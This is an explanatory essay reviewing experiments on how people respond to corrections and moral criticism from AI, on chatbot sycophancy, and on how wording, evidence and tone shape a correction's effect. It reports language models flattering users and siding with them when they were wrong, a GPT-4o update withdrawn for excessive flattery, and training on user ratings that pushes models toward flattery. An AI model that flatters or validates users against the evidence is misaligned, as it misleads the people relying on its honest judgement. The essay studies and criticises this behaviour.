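For the same reason, the experiment is only indirect evidence about unwelcome corrections. The harsh grade was bad news for an imaginary student, and the teacher lost nothing by accepting it. Teachers might react quite differently if an AI said their own grades were too generous. The marked answers also made the right grade easy to work out. In real grading, teachers would have less to check a recommendation against, and might defer to the AI more or rely more on their own judgement.

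People do not always accept an AI's harsh verdict on someone else. Loconte and colleagues studied how 373 people responded to an AI's judgements about whether someone was lying. Participants' own judgements differed most from the AI's when it was confident that the person was lying. People may want stronger grounds for calling someone a liar than for giving a piece of work a low grade, because the accusation is a judgement on the person's character. But the study did not include a human making the same accusations, and people might be just as reluctant to call someone a liar on another person's word.

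## Does telling people they behaved badly work as well from an AI?

An AI's criticism is probably least persuasive when it concerns how someone treated a friend or relative, because people can easily object that the AI doesn't know the history behind the quarrel.

The most direct test comes from research on *sycophancy*, an AI's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its user more than is warranted. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 LLMs took the user's side. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask strangers whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged every writer to be in the wrong, but the LLMs sided with the writer in 51 percent of cases on average. On general requests for advice, the LLMs endorsed what the user had done or planned to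 do about 87 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for human advisers. The 87 and 39 percent figures exclude the many replies that neither clearly endorsed nor clearly disapproved. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current chatbots may behave differently.

### The same verdict under two names

In one of their experiments, 801 Americans imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the forum. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reproduce the stories in a preprint of the same title. In one story, a man spends Christmas at the home of his brother, whose wife had miscarried three weeks earlier. He tells his parents and then his siblings that his own wife is pregnant, and his sister-in-law bursts into tears when she finds out. In another, a 15-year-old tells her mother's family that it was her aunt who raised her.

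Participants then read a reply that either endorsed or condemned what they had supposedly done. The critical reply to the Christmas story called the announcement inconsiderate and suggested that such insensitivity might be why the sister-in-law wasn't close to the family. An LLM wrote every reply, but the researchers told some participants that the reply came from an AI and others that it came from another person. Participants rated how right their behaviour had been, and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change something about themselves. They also rated their *performance trust* in the adviser, which is the belief that it is capable and dependable, and their *moral trust*, which is the belief that it is honest and well-meaning.

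| Measure | Endorsement instead of disapproval | Human label instead of AI label |
|---|---|---|
| How right people felt | +1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | Not significant |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) | Not significant |
| Quality of the reply | +0.90 (0.56 to 1.25) | +0.64 (0.30 to 0.99) |
| Performance trust | +0.68 (0.33 to 1.02) | +0.56 (0.22 to 0.90) |
| Moral trust | +0.68 (0.26 to 1.09) | +1.09 (0.71 to 1.47) |
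| Intention to return for advice | +0.96 (0.55 to 1.38) | +0.67 (0.26 to 1.08) |

The figures are regression coefficients in points, with 95 percent intervals, on scales from 1 to 7 (0 to 7 for trust). People thought considerably less of the adviser, especially its morals, when they believed it was an AI. But the label made no significant difference to how right they felt, whether they would make amends, or the gap between endorsement and disapproval. That gap would have been narrower under the AI label if people had taken less notice of what an AI told them.

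Few experiments on unwelcome corrections compare both AI with humans and bad news with good. This experiment does, and it found no sign that people discount an AI's moral criticism.

Participants also wrote a message to the other person in the dispute. Across the imagined disputes, 75 percent of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had read an endorsement. An apology in one's own words is better evidence than a rating, although nobody had to send it. Cheng and colleagues do not break these percentages down by label.

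### How much the experiment could have missed

The label split the participants in the same way as the content of the reply did, so the margin of error for the label's effect should be similar, at about a third of a point. An estimated gap of 0.3 points between the labels would therefore not have been significant, and the true gap could then have been as large as 0.6 points. That is more than half of the 1.04 points by which endorsement reduced people's willingness to make amends. Relative to the spread of people's answers, it is also about as large as the gap that Ballot and colleagues found in their COVID-19 debates, so the two results may not conflict.

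The experiment also doesn't establish that criticism lowered anyone's opinion of their behaviour, because every participant read either an endorsement or a criticism. The published percentages imply that people rated their behaviour at about 5.1 after an endorsement and 3.6 after a criticism. If they would have given themselves 5.1 without any advice, the criticism lowered their rating by 1.5 points and the endorsement had no effect. But if they would have given themselves 3.6, the endorsement raised their rating by 1.5 points and the criticism had no effect. In that case, there was no effect of criticism for an AI label to reduce, and we could learn nothing about discounting from the finding that the labels did equally well.

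Cheng and colleagues explain that they left out a neutral reply because people often took neutral replies as approval. A group that read no reply would have avoided that problem.

Participants were also defending somebody else's behaviour. Someone who has never upset a grieving sister-in-law can easily admit fault on a stranger's behalf, whoever the critic is. "Another person" is also a weak comparison for the AI, since a close friend's disapproval might have counted for more than a stranger's.

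People may also have doubted the human label, because the replies were in a neutral, rather machine-like style. But the label changed their ratings of the adviser by as much as a point, so such doubts can't fully explain why it made no significant difference to their judgements.

In a separate experiment with 804 people, the researchers gave some participants replies that sounded like a close friend. The friendlier tone made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends.

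### Real quarrels

Another 800 people each talked to an LLM for eight rounds about a real conflict from their own lives. The researchers recruited only people who had been through something very similar to one of four situations, such as leaving someone out of a party or interfering in a friend's love life. They instructed the LLM to treat the participant's actions either as reasonable and morally acceptable or as unreasonable and morally unacceptable.

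People who talked to the approving LLM rated themselves 1.03 points more in the right (0.81 to 1.26) and were 0.49 points less willing to make amends (0.22 to 0.75). Both differences are smaller than in the imagined disputes. Any adviser may have less influence in a real dispute because participants know their own side in detail, have often settled on a view of it, and would have to apologise themselves.

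Everyone who discussed their real conduct in this experiment knew that the adviser was an AI, so the experiment can't show whether a person's criticism would have worked better. Cheng and colleagues compared the AI and human labels only for imagined conduct. Ballot and colleagues passed an LLM off as a human in a live debate, and the same method could work for discussions of real quarrels.

The critical LLM was not honest either, because it condemned people whatever they told it. The situations were deliberately ambiguous, so some of these people had probably done nothing wrong and would have been right to ignore the criticism. An AI that criticized people only when it had reason to might have influenced them more, and would probably have annoyed fewer of them. Participants rated the critical LLM lower than the approving one for quality (by 0.46 points), performance trust (0.43) and moral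 trust (0.45), and were less inclined to use it again (0.61).

### Advisers whom people trust less but follow as much

Other experiments on moral and legal judgement have found the same gap between what people think of an AI and how much it influences them. Aydin and Malle (2024), in *Dissociated Responses to AI*, asked people to judge two difficult legal cases, one about whether to grant a prisoner parole and the other about whether to accept an insanity plea. Participants rated their opinion from 0 to 100, read an argument for or against from a "legal advisor" or an "AI legal advisor", and then rated it again.

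In the first study, 196 people heard from one adviser on each case. In the second, 211 people considered a single case and heard from both advisers, who took opposite sides.

| Study and case | Shift after an argument for | Shift after an argument against | Approval of human adviser | Approval of AI adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One adviser, parole | +5.1 | −8.9 | 62.0 | 54.1 |
| One adviser, insanity | +8.8 | −7.3 | 59.0 | 49.1 |
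| Opposing advisers, parole | +1.8 | −4.8 | 62.1 | 50.6 |
| Opposing advisers, insanity | +7.3 | −2.5 | 68.7 | 45.4 |

The arguments were about equally persuasive whether they were labeled as coming from an AI or a human, but people approved of the AI less (in the first parole case, this difference just missed significance). As in the study by Cheng and colleagues, the AI scored slightly lower than the human on performance trust (3.14 against 3.47 on a scale from 0 to 5) and much lower on moral trust (2.54 against 3.48).

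There is moderate evidence that the two advisers were equally persuasive. In three of the four comparisons, a Bayesian analysis favoured no difference by between four and six to one. In the fourth, the insanity case of the first study, it did so by only two to one, which Aydin and Malle call inconclusive. They chose their sample sizes to detect differences of 0.4 standard deviations, so they could have missed smaller ones.

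Aydin and Malle also report that people's approval and trust were uncorrelated with how far their opinions moved, which they take as a sign that people judge the argument and the adviser separately. That may be right, but the correlations are weak evidence for it. A persuasive argument against parole lowers people's scores, and Aydin and Malle do not say whether they reversed the sign of those changes before calculating the correlations. If they didn't, increases and decreases would tend to cancel out, and the correlation could be close to zero even if people changed their opinions more for advisers they trusted.

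The participants were onlookers who had started near the middle of the scale, so the advice didn't contradict a firm belief or criticise anyone's behaviour. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) used dilemmas closer to ordinary life, in which people choose between helping themselves and helping somebody else. Everyone read advice written by an LLM, which the researchers attributed to either an LLM or a human philosopher. Participants rated the philosopher as more trustworthy, but the advice changed their judgements equally whichever source it was attributed to. Some of the advice may have been welcome, since people don't always mind hearing that they can put themselves first.

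Landes and colleagues ran two further experiments on why people follow such advice. In one, participants first dealt with an LLM that gave either sensible answers or inappropriate, rambling ones. The quality of these answers had no significant effect on how persuasive its moral advice was. Prahl and Van Swol found that people usually stop relying on an algorithm after seeing it make a bad forecast, but moral advice, unlike a forecast, is seldom proved right or wrong.

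In the other experiment, the LLM gave good reasons, absurd reasons or no reasons for its recommendation. Good reasons were no more persuasive than none, though absurd ones may have made the advice less persuasive. So the AI may be matching the human for some reason other than people ignoring the source and weighing the argument. Participants seem to have accepted any recommendation that sounded good enough.

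This is quite unlike the debunking dialogues, which depended heavily on evidence. Someone who believes the moon landing was faked can learn something new about the flag, but someone wondering whether to help a friend already knows most of the considerations and may mainly want a second opinion. If so, much of the effect of an AI telling people they behaved badly could come from the verdict alone.

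What people think of an adviser is sometimes related to its influence. In the imagined disputes, the difference between the effects of endorsement and disapproval was larger among participants who thought the adviser was objective. But they rated its objectivity after reading the reply, so the ratings may partly reflect whether they agreed with it.

### Warning people about flattery

If people judge a message separately from its source, lowering their opinion of the source should not protect them from flattery. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,610 people who discussed a real conflict with an LLM that always took their side. Above the chat, they saw either no label, a statement that the chatbot was AI, a warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, or the same warning with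 a sentence about harm to relationships and well-being.

The plain AI label had no measurable effect, which makes sense if people already knew they were talking to an AI. The two warnings lowered moral trust by 0.18 and 0.16 standard deviations, and each lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11. Neither warning significantly changed how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change how people see a flattering AI but don't reliably reduce its influence.

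The two warnings lowered people's sense of being right by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, nearly as much as they lowered perceived objectivity. Only the effect on objectivity was statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the two effects differ. Ibrahim and colleagues had decided in advance to call a warning ineffective only if the data ruled out an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations. The intervals for people's sense of being right include improvements of up to 0.19 and 0.20, so by that rule the result is inconclusive. By the same rule, the longer warning was ineffective at making people more willing to make amends, since the interval includes improvements of at most 0.09.

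Even so, any benefit of the warnings was small. People who read warnings throughout the conversation that the chatbot might validate them when they were wrong still took most of the validation at face value. They also felt just as understood and cared for. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest this may be because people accept a general warning but assume it applies to somebody else.

### Chatbots that disagree

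Disagreeing with users hurts a chatbot's reputation more in politics than in personal disputes. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 people in total for *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. In the first, as Hedrih (2026) describes in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, participants discussed gun control with GPT-4o. The researchers told the chatbot to validate participants' views, told it to question them, or gave it no instructions. A control group talked about dogs and cats. The second experiment used abortion, immigration and universal healthcare, and the third added chatbots from other companies.

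People considered the chatbot that disagreed with them highly biased and the one that flattered them unbiased, but their views shifted after talking to either one. Compared with the control group, attitudes became 2.28 percentage points less extreme after the disagreeing chatbot and 2.68 points more extreme after the flattering one, according to figures in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025). People also became less certain of their views after disagreement.

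This study usefully complements the experiments on personal disputes because its control group shows that the AI's disagreement had an effect of its own. But the effect was small, and someone whose attitude becomes less extreme usually stays on the same side of the issue. Flattery and disagreement changed attitudes by similar amounts, but this doesn't show that people gave them equal weight, because someone who already strongly supports gun control has far more room to become less extreme than more extreme.

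The third experiment tested facts separately from validation and challenge. Only when the chatbots supplied facts did flattering and disagreeing ones differ in their effect on how extreme people's attitudes were. People's enjoyment of the conversation depended mainly on whether the chatbot validated them. A disagreeing chatbot therefore seems to change political attitudes through the facts it offers, while its disagreement makes it unpopular.

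The accusation of bias does not by itself show that people discounted what the chatbot said. People can only find out that a chatbot disagrees with them by talking to it, so the disagreement probably caused much of the perceived bias. Expecting bias can weaken an AI's corrections, as DiGiuseppe and Robison found by warning people beforehand. In Rathje and colleagues' experiments, people may have discounted the chatbot for seeming biased and still changed their views, but less than they would have otherwise. The experiments had no human opponent for comparison, and people accuse human opponents of bias too.

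When people wrote down their impressions after live discussions of real quarrels, 7 percent of those who had talked to the flattering LLM mentioned that it was objective or unbiased, similar to the 8 percent among those who had talked to the critical one. Perhaps people associate bias with politics more than with a dispute about a party invitation. But people volunteered these remarks, and asking them directly might have revealed a difference.

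A chatbot can keep users' trust without taking their side. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), a small experiment with about 80 people, average trust was 5.17 for a chatbot that reinforced participants' opinions, 5.49 for one that gave a balanced view and 4.56 for one that opposed them. People may object to one-sided opposition more than to hearing the other side.

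Some people discredit a chatbot because it contradicts them. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) describes a novice who brought a mistaken theory about a machine-learning problem to a chatbot designed to flatter less. The chatbot disagreed, but the novice kept the theory and later rated the chatbot as unreliable because it had named a different cause. This is a clear case of source derogation, in which the novice treated the disagreement as proof that the critic was incompetent. Most other participants could not tell this chatbot's style from that of a more flattering one.

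People can also escape a chatbot's criticism by switching to another chatbot, but it is much harder to replace a sister or a flatmate after an argument. Participants in Rathje and colleagues' experiments consistently chose flattering chatbots over disagreeing ones, which gives developers a commercial reason to build flattering ones. In Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, the social psychologist Anat Perry said of the friction that advice from real people can cause, "It doesn't make us feel good, this friction, but we learn from it."

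Flattery may make that friction harder to bear. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, reports five studies with 3,075 people, one of which lasted three weeks. Sycophantic AI gave people emotional support straight away, but over time they became less satisfied with their interactions with other people. A person used to constant approval may therefore resent criticism from humans as well as from machines. If so, an experiment that only compared criticism labelled as human with criticism labelled as AI would find no difference.

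## How should an AI that does not flatter deliver a correction?

Developers can change how a chatbot words its corrections more easily than they can change what people think of AI. Most experiments on wording compare one AI message with another, so they show which corrections work better, but usually not whether people would have accepted the same words more readily from a person.

### Evidence and authority

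An AI can correct a claim by explaining why it is false, or by pointing out that experts or officials reject it. *AI Claims Authority* (Chen, Dai and Mou, 2026) compared these approaches in corrections labeled as coming from a human, an AI, or both. The AI lost credibility when it relied on authority. The loss was smaller among people who believed more strongly in the machine heuristic, and among those with more authoritarian personalities. But these results are about credibility, and people's ratings of a source often differ from its effect on their beliefs.

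The result need not conflict with the experiment by Xu and colleagues, in which people believed a vaccine correction more when it came from China's National Health Commission than when it came from a chatbot. In that experiment, the commission was speaking for itself. When a chatbot cites a health authority, people have to trust both the authority and the chatbot's account of its position. If the chatbot gives the evidence and a link, people can check what it says.

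The source an AI cites also matters. Zhu, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Citation Choices in AI-Generated Fact-Checking*, had 682 Americans read partisan fake news followed by an AI's verdict. When the fake news favoured participants' own side, the correction worked better if the AI cited a source from that side.

An AI can cite a friendly source without tricking the reader, because a friendly source can be better evidence. Suppose a newspaper that supports a party rejects 50 percent of the false rumours that help the party and 2 percent of the true ones, while a newspaper that opposes the party rejects 90 percent and 30 percent. The friendly newspaper is then 25 times as likely to reject a false rumour as a true one, and the hostile newspaper only three times as likely, so a reader who gives more weight to the friendly newspaper's rejection is reasoning well.

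### Detail and confidence

In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) asked 304 Americans to judge 24 claims each, half factual and half matters of opinion. Participants rated each claim from 0 to 100, read an AI's reply, then rated the claim again. Some replies gave one fact and one source, while others gave several of each, with statistics. The tone was hedged ("I'm not sure"), neutral or highly confident ("Undoubtedly").

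| Tone of the reply | Average shift towards the AI's position | Ratings that moved away from it |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 10.6 points | 22.7% |
| Neutral | 15.6 points | 17.6% |
| Highly confident | 13.2 points | 17.5% |

Detailed replies shifted beliefs by about 3.7 points more than brief ones (95 percent interval roughly 1.4 to 6.0). They also made people more likely to change sides, from thinking a claim true to thinking it false or the reverse. Compared with a hedged tone, a neutral tone made people more likely to change sides, but a highly confident one did not. On a rough calculation, the advantage of neutral over highly confident replies is only just larger than its margin of error, but there is little sign that sounding highly confident helps an AI change people's minds.

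Participants misread which side the AI was on in about 10 percent of cases. When they did, 75 percent of their ratings moved away from its actual position, compared with 13 percent when they understood it. Some apparent resistance to AI may therefore be confusion, which the AI would reduce by stating its verdict plainly.

These results come from people who were fairly easy to persuade. About 94 percent had at least moderate trust in AI, and most had little reason to care whether the claims were true. Participants with stronger initial beliefs changed their views less. But the benefit of detail is consistent with experiments by Costello and colleagues, in which a debunking dialogue lost most of its effect when the AI had to argue without evidence.

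A correction can also fail because it comes too late in the reply. In Chicago Booth Review's *Should AI Disagree with You?* (2026), the behavioural scientist Oleg Urminsky describes how ChatGPT answered slanted questions, such as what the health benefits of caffeine are. It tended to list the benefits in detail and add a short caveat about the risks, which was not enough to change what people believed afterwards. Urminsky's team had more success when the system broadened the question. When Microsoft's search engine Bing turned "Why is nuclear energy dangerous?" into a question about both risks and benefits, the slant in people's wording no longer affected their beliefs.

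### Listening and respect

An AI's tone may have more effect on whether people will listen to it again than on whether they change their minds. *Reducing political polarization through conversations with artificial intelligence* (Hruschka and Appel, 2026) reports two experiments with 1,035 Americans. Each participant discussed the topic on which they held the most extreme view: gun regulation, aid to Ukraine, energy or the federal budget. They knew their opponent was an AI.

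One version of the chatbot argued bluntly. Another used *conversational receptiveness*, which means acknowledging the other person's view, softening one's claims and avoiding flat contradiction. This second version also used *active listening*, mainly by asking questions. A control group talked to a chatbot about firefighters.

Both chatbots made people's positions less extreme than the control group's, by 0.27 standard deviations for the receptive one and 0.28 for the blunt one. The other results depended much more on style:

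| Outcome | Advantage of the receptive chatbot over the blunt one, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Holding a less extreme position | −0.04 (not significant) |
| Warmth towards people who disagree | 0.55 |
| Willingness to talk to a person who disagrees | 0.29 |
| Willingness to talk to the same AI again | 1.35 |

The experiments were precise enough to rule out a difference in persuasion of more than about 0.2 standard deviations in either direction. But the effect on willingness to return is one of the largest in this field. If people's answers followed a bell curve, there would be about an 83 percent chance that a random person who had talked to the receptive chatbot would be more willing to return than a random person who had talked to the blunt one.

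Receptive language includes hedging, which weakened the AI's influence in the experiment by Wu and colleagues. An AI could instead acknowledge the person's reasoning with a phrase like "I can see why that looked convincing" and then say clearly whether the claim is right. Adding "this might possibly be wrong" makes its verdict unclear. Hruschka and Appel tested receptive language with the hedging included, so we don't know whether it would work as well without it.

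Heide-Jørgensen, Eady and Rasmussen (2025), in *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate*, tested some of these features separately. They asked 3,340 British and American party supporters to write about a political issue that mattered to them. An LLM then wrote an objection, which the researchers presented as a reply from another social media user. Each objection was respectful or mocking, used evidence or emotion, and was open or closed to compromise. It also presented its author as a supporter of one party, the other, or neither.

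Evidence and respect both made people more open to other views. Respect also raised the share of high-quality replies by nine percentage points, evidence raised it by six, and openness to compromise raised it by five. A high-quality reply gave a clear reason or offered compromise, without insults or partisan attacks. None of the three changed people's positions or their certainty. Everybody read an objection, so the experiment can't show whether objections themselves had any effect.

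Mockery also made the opponent seem less well informed and their arguments weaker, whether the objection used evidence or emotion. Rudeness therefore makes it easier to dismiss a critic as incompetent. Because participants thought the critic was a person, we can't tell whether rudeness would damage an AI's credibility more or less.

Evidence had a larger effect in the debunking dialogues, probably because a fact can remove someone's reason for believing a conspiracy theory, while no single fact settles how far a government should restrict guns. When an AI corrects someone's facts, it shouldn't treat their values as errors too.

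Another way to soften a correction is *bypassing*, or offering true information that supports a different conclusion without attacking the false claim directly. *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence Chatbots to Employ Bypassing and Correction Strategies* (Calabrese, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested this on misinformation about contraceptives. A chatbot that combined bypassing with correction reduced false beliefs and seemed warmer and more competent than one that only corrected. Someone who wrongly believes that a contraceptive causes infertility, for example, could learn both that it doesn't and that it has benefits they hadn't considered. The two-sided vaccine corrections that Xu and colleagues tested were similarly considerate, since they acknowledged people's worries before answering them.

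### Giving the AI a human name

If people discount corrections from AI, a developer might be tempted to present the AI as human. The best evidence that this would help comes from the COVID-19 debates, in which belief fell by 5.9 points more under a human label, though that is probably an overestimate.

The deception would also be hard to maintain. About a third of otherwise eligible participants in those debates realized or suspected that the human label was false. If a third of the remaining believers noticed in each new conversation, only (2/3)⁵, or 13 percent, would still believe they were talking to a person after five conversations. In the coding tutorial run by Morris and Maes, learners who doubted the human label put in less effort than learners who knew they had an AI. A company that passes its AI off as human could expect most regular customers to find out, and some to doubt its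 earlier corrections too.

A simpler objection is that an AI with a false identity gives people one false belief while trying to correct another, and withholds information they could use to judge its advice.

An AI can use humanlike cues without pretending to be human. *Designing chatbots for misinformation correction* (Ho, Wijaya and Ou, 2025) found that such cues increased people's trust in a correcting chatbot and their willingness to share its corrections. But those results don't show that people believed the corrections more. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments on personal disputes, replies that sounded like a close friend's had no significant effect on how right people felt they were.

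*AI disclosure labels may do more harm than good* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI labels made true science posts less credible and false ones more credible. This is a good reason to doubt that the word "AI" helps people judge accuracy, but not a reason to hide that a correction comes from an AI. People would learn more from a record of how often the AI is right on the subject. In the experiments by Amaddio and colleagues, prior beliefs mattered less when people learned that a fact-checker was 97 percent accurate.

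### When a persuasive AI is wrong

An AI that people believe can also mislead them. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* reports an early example, an experiment with 2,159 Americans that used ChatGPT 3.5 to check 40 political headlines, half of them true. ChatGPT labeled 18 of the 20 false headlines false and gave an uncertain verdict on the other two. It labeled three of the 20 true headlines true and four false, and gave an uncertain verdict on the other 13.

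When people had to read ChatGPT's fact-checks, the share who believed the four true headlines it had wrongly called false fell by 12.75 percentage points (6.89 to 18.67). The share who believed the two false headlines it was unsure about rose by 9.12 points (1.69 to 16.35). Fact-checks written by people increased the gap between belief in true and false headlines by 18 points.

ChatGPT was unsure about 15 headlines, and 13 of them were true. Anyone who noticed how readily it rejected false headlines could reasonably believe a headline more because ChatGPT was unsure about it. The problem was that its expressions of doubt did not show people how likely a headline was to be true.

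Newer systems do better, and their fact-checks made beliefs more accurate in the 2026 experiment by Renault and colleagues. The harm that ChatGPT 3.5 caused is therefore a poor guide to the average effect of a current chatbot, but a better guide to the effect of its mistakes.

People can also follow an AI when there is no special reason to think it is right. In Wu and colleagues' opinion task, the AI was equally likely to support or oppose a participant's view, regardless of the merits. Agreement with the AI still rose from 50 to 65.2 percent after people read its comments. On factual claims, where the AI was always correct, agreement rose only slightly more, from 63.3 to 80.0 percent.

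### Correction in proportion to the evidence

A developer shouldn't judge a correction by how much it changes people's minds. Suppose an AI disputes 100 claims. It has strong evidence in 70 cases and is wrong about one of them. It has weak evidence in the other 30 and is wrong about nine. If it argues equally hard every time and leaves people 95 percent sure that each claim is false, they will be far too confident in the weak cases, when they should be only about 70 percent sure. A better AI would be less persuasive in those 30 cases because it would tell people how weak its evidence was.

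In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, hedged replies shifted beliefs by about a third less than neutral ones. That is desirable when the AI lacks good evidence, but a drawback when it has it. If the AI also hedges to be polite, people can't tell whether a hedge means the evidence is weak.

Someone might object that people give too little weight to advice, so an AI should exaggerate to compensate. Take the earlier example of a person who guesses that a jar holds 40 coins when it really holds 80. If they move 35 percent of the way towards any advice, an honest estimate of 80 brings them only to 54. To bring them to 80, the AI would have to say

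40 + (80 − 40) / 0.35 ≈ 154

But someone who trusts the AI completely would then believe there were 154 coins. Anyone who later counts the coins would have reason to discount its next estimate even more. Exaggeration works only if the AI knows how much each person will discount its advice and nobody finds out.

An AI should show the evidence for its correction, because people who can check that evidence themselves have less reason to discount the correction and don't have to trust the AI.

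### Why users' ratings reward agreement

Urminsky explains in the Chicago Booth Review podcast that a chatbot first learns to predict text and then learns which replies people give a thumbs up. Participants in several of the experiments on sycophancy preferred replies that took their side, so this training can teach a chatbot to flatter even if nobody intends it.

A small preference can have a large effect. In a standard model of this training, the reward for a reply depends on how often people choose it over an alternative. If people choose flattery over a correction 60 percent of the time, the difference in reward is

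ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41

Training then changes how often the model flatters:

odds of flattery after training = odds before training × e^(0.41 / β)

Here β measures how strongly the training keeps the model close to its original behaviour. With a β of 0.1, the odds of flattery become about 58 times as high. A model that flattered in 10 percent of such cases would then flatter in about 86 percent of them, even though four people in ten preferred the correction. These numbers are invented, and real training is messier, but the example shows how an AI can come to flatter much more than its users asked for.

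In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because its responses were too flattering. Peters reports in *OpenAI says its GPT-4o update could be ‘uncomfortable, unsettling, and cause distress’* that OpenAI had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training and admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

In this model of training, a developer can counter flattery by adding a separate reward for accuracy, which has to exceed 0.41 in this example before training favours the correction. The developer can also collect ratings later, because Dana might give a thumbs up to a chatbot that praises her chart, then regret it when her manager finds the mistake.

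The developer can also make corrections more pleasant. If people liked an accurate correction as much as flattery, both would earn the same reward, and training on people's ratings would no longer push the model towards flattery. Hruschka and Appel's results are encouraging because their receptive chatbot was far more popular than the blunt one and just as persuasive. But they did not compare the receptive chatbot with one that agreed with people, so users might still leave it for one that flatters them.

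### OpenAI's rules and tests

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for how its models should behave. *Enterprise Sycophancy* (2026) quotes the February 2025 version, in which the company wrote that an assistant should not agree to everything but "may politely push back" when a request conflicts with established principles or the user's best interests. "May" permits disagreement without requiring it, and the passage is about requests more than mistaken beliefs.

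OpenAI has since addressed false beliefs more directly, with an August 2026 update that clarified how its models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). In October it reorganised the document around five values, including honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It also removed most of the detailed guidance on style, according to its announcement in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). Removing that guidance presumably leaves more of the wording of a correction to the model's judgement.

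OpenAI wrote 596 test prompts to measure how well its models follow the Model Spec, and had GPT-5 Thinking grade the replies. Guo and Wolfe (2026) report in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* that overall compliance rose from 72 percent for GPT-4o to 89 percent for GPT-5 Thinking. The later GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 84 and 87 percent. They found improvements in honesty and other areas, but warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously.

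These scores are weak evidence about sycophancy in particular. The prompts cover 225 parts of the document, with fewer than three prompts per part on average. The top-scoring model was also the grader, although people checked the grading instructions against their own judgements. Most of the prompts are simple everyday requests, but a model may be more likely to give in when a user keeps insisting. OpenAI has released newer models since the test.

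The test also measures only what the model writes, so a chatbot could pass every prompt about honesty while its users ignored its corrections or moved to a more agreeable rival. To find out whether this happens, a developer could randomly give some users a less agreeable version for several months. The developer would need to track whether those users fixed their mistakes as well as whether they stayed, since measuring retention alone would favour flattery again.

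### One claim and three replies

Suppose Dana shows a chatbot a draft report on a training course for customer service staff. Complaints fell from 200 in the quarter before the course to 140 in the quarter after it, and she has written that the course cut complaints by 30 percent. Her spreadsheet shows that orders fell from 10,000 to 7,000 over the same period, so customers complained about 2 percent of orders in both quarters.

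A flattering chatbot might reply, "Great work! A 30 percent drop is an impressive result, and your chart makes the case clearly. You may also want to mention order numbers." The last sentence hints at the mistake, but Dana could easily take it for a minor suggestion.

A blunt AI might reply, "This is undoubtedly wrong. Any competent analyst would know that you can't draw this conclusion." The verdict is correct, but Dana doesn't learn why, and she has an excuse to dismiss the critic as rude.

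A reply that follows the research might be: "These figures don't show that the course reduced complaints. Complaints fell by 30 percent, but orders fell by the same share, so the complaint rate stayed at 2 percent of orders. I can see why the drop looked like a success, because it came right after the course. The course may still have helped in ways that don't show up in the totals. Do you have separate figures for staff who took it and staff who didn't?"

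| Feature of the third reply | Evidence for it | Main weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| It opens with a plain verdict | Wu and colleagues found that people often moved the wrong way when they misread the AI's position. Urminsky found that a closing caveat was not enough. | Neither tested the same correction at the start and at the end |
| It gives figures instead of appealing to what analysts know | AI lost credibility by relying on authority, and detailed replies changed more minds | The result on authority concerns credibility, not belief |
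| It leaves out "undoubtedly" | A highly confident tone did no better than a neutral one | The difference between the two was small and uncertain |
| It acknowledges her reasoning and asks a question | Hruschka and Appel found that people were much more willing to return to a receptive chatbot | The topics were political, and the style did not change more minds |
| It does not insult her | Heide-Jørgensen and colleagues found that respect made people more open to other views | Participants thought the critic was a person |
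| It says what the figures leave open | Hedged replies changed beliefs less, so people do respond to stated doubt | Nobody tested whether they respond by the right amount |

Dana might answer that she still thinks the course worked. If she adds that the 7,000 orders leave out a large batch that the company recorded late, the chatbot should recalculate, because that could change the complaint rate. If she only repeats that everyone was pleased with the course, the chatbot can agree that this is good to hear but should stand by the 2 percent.
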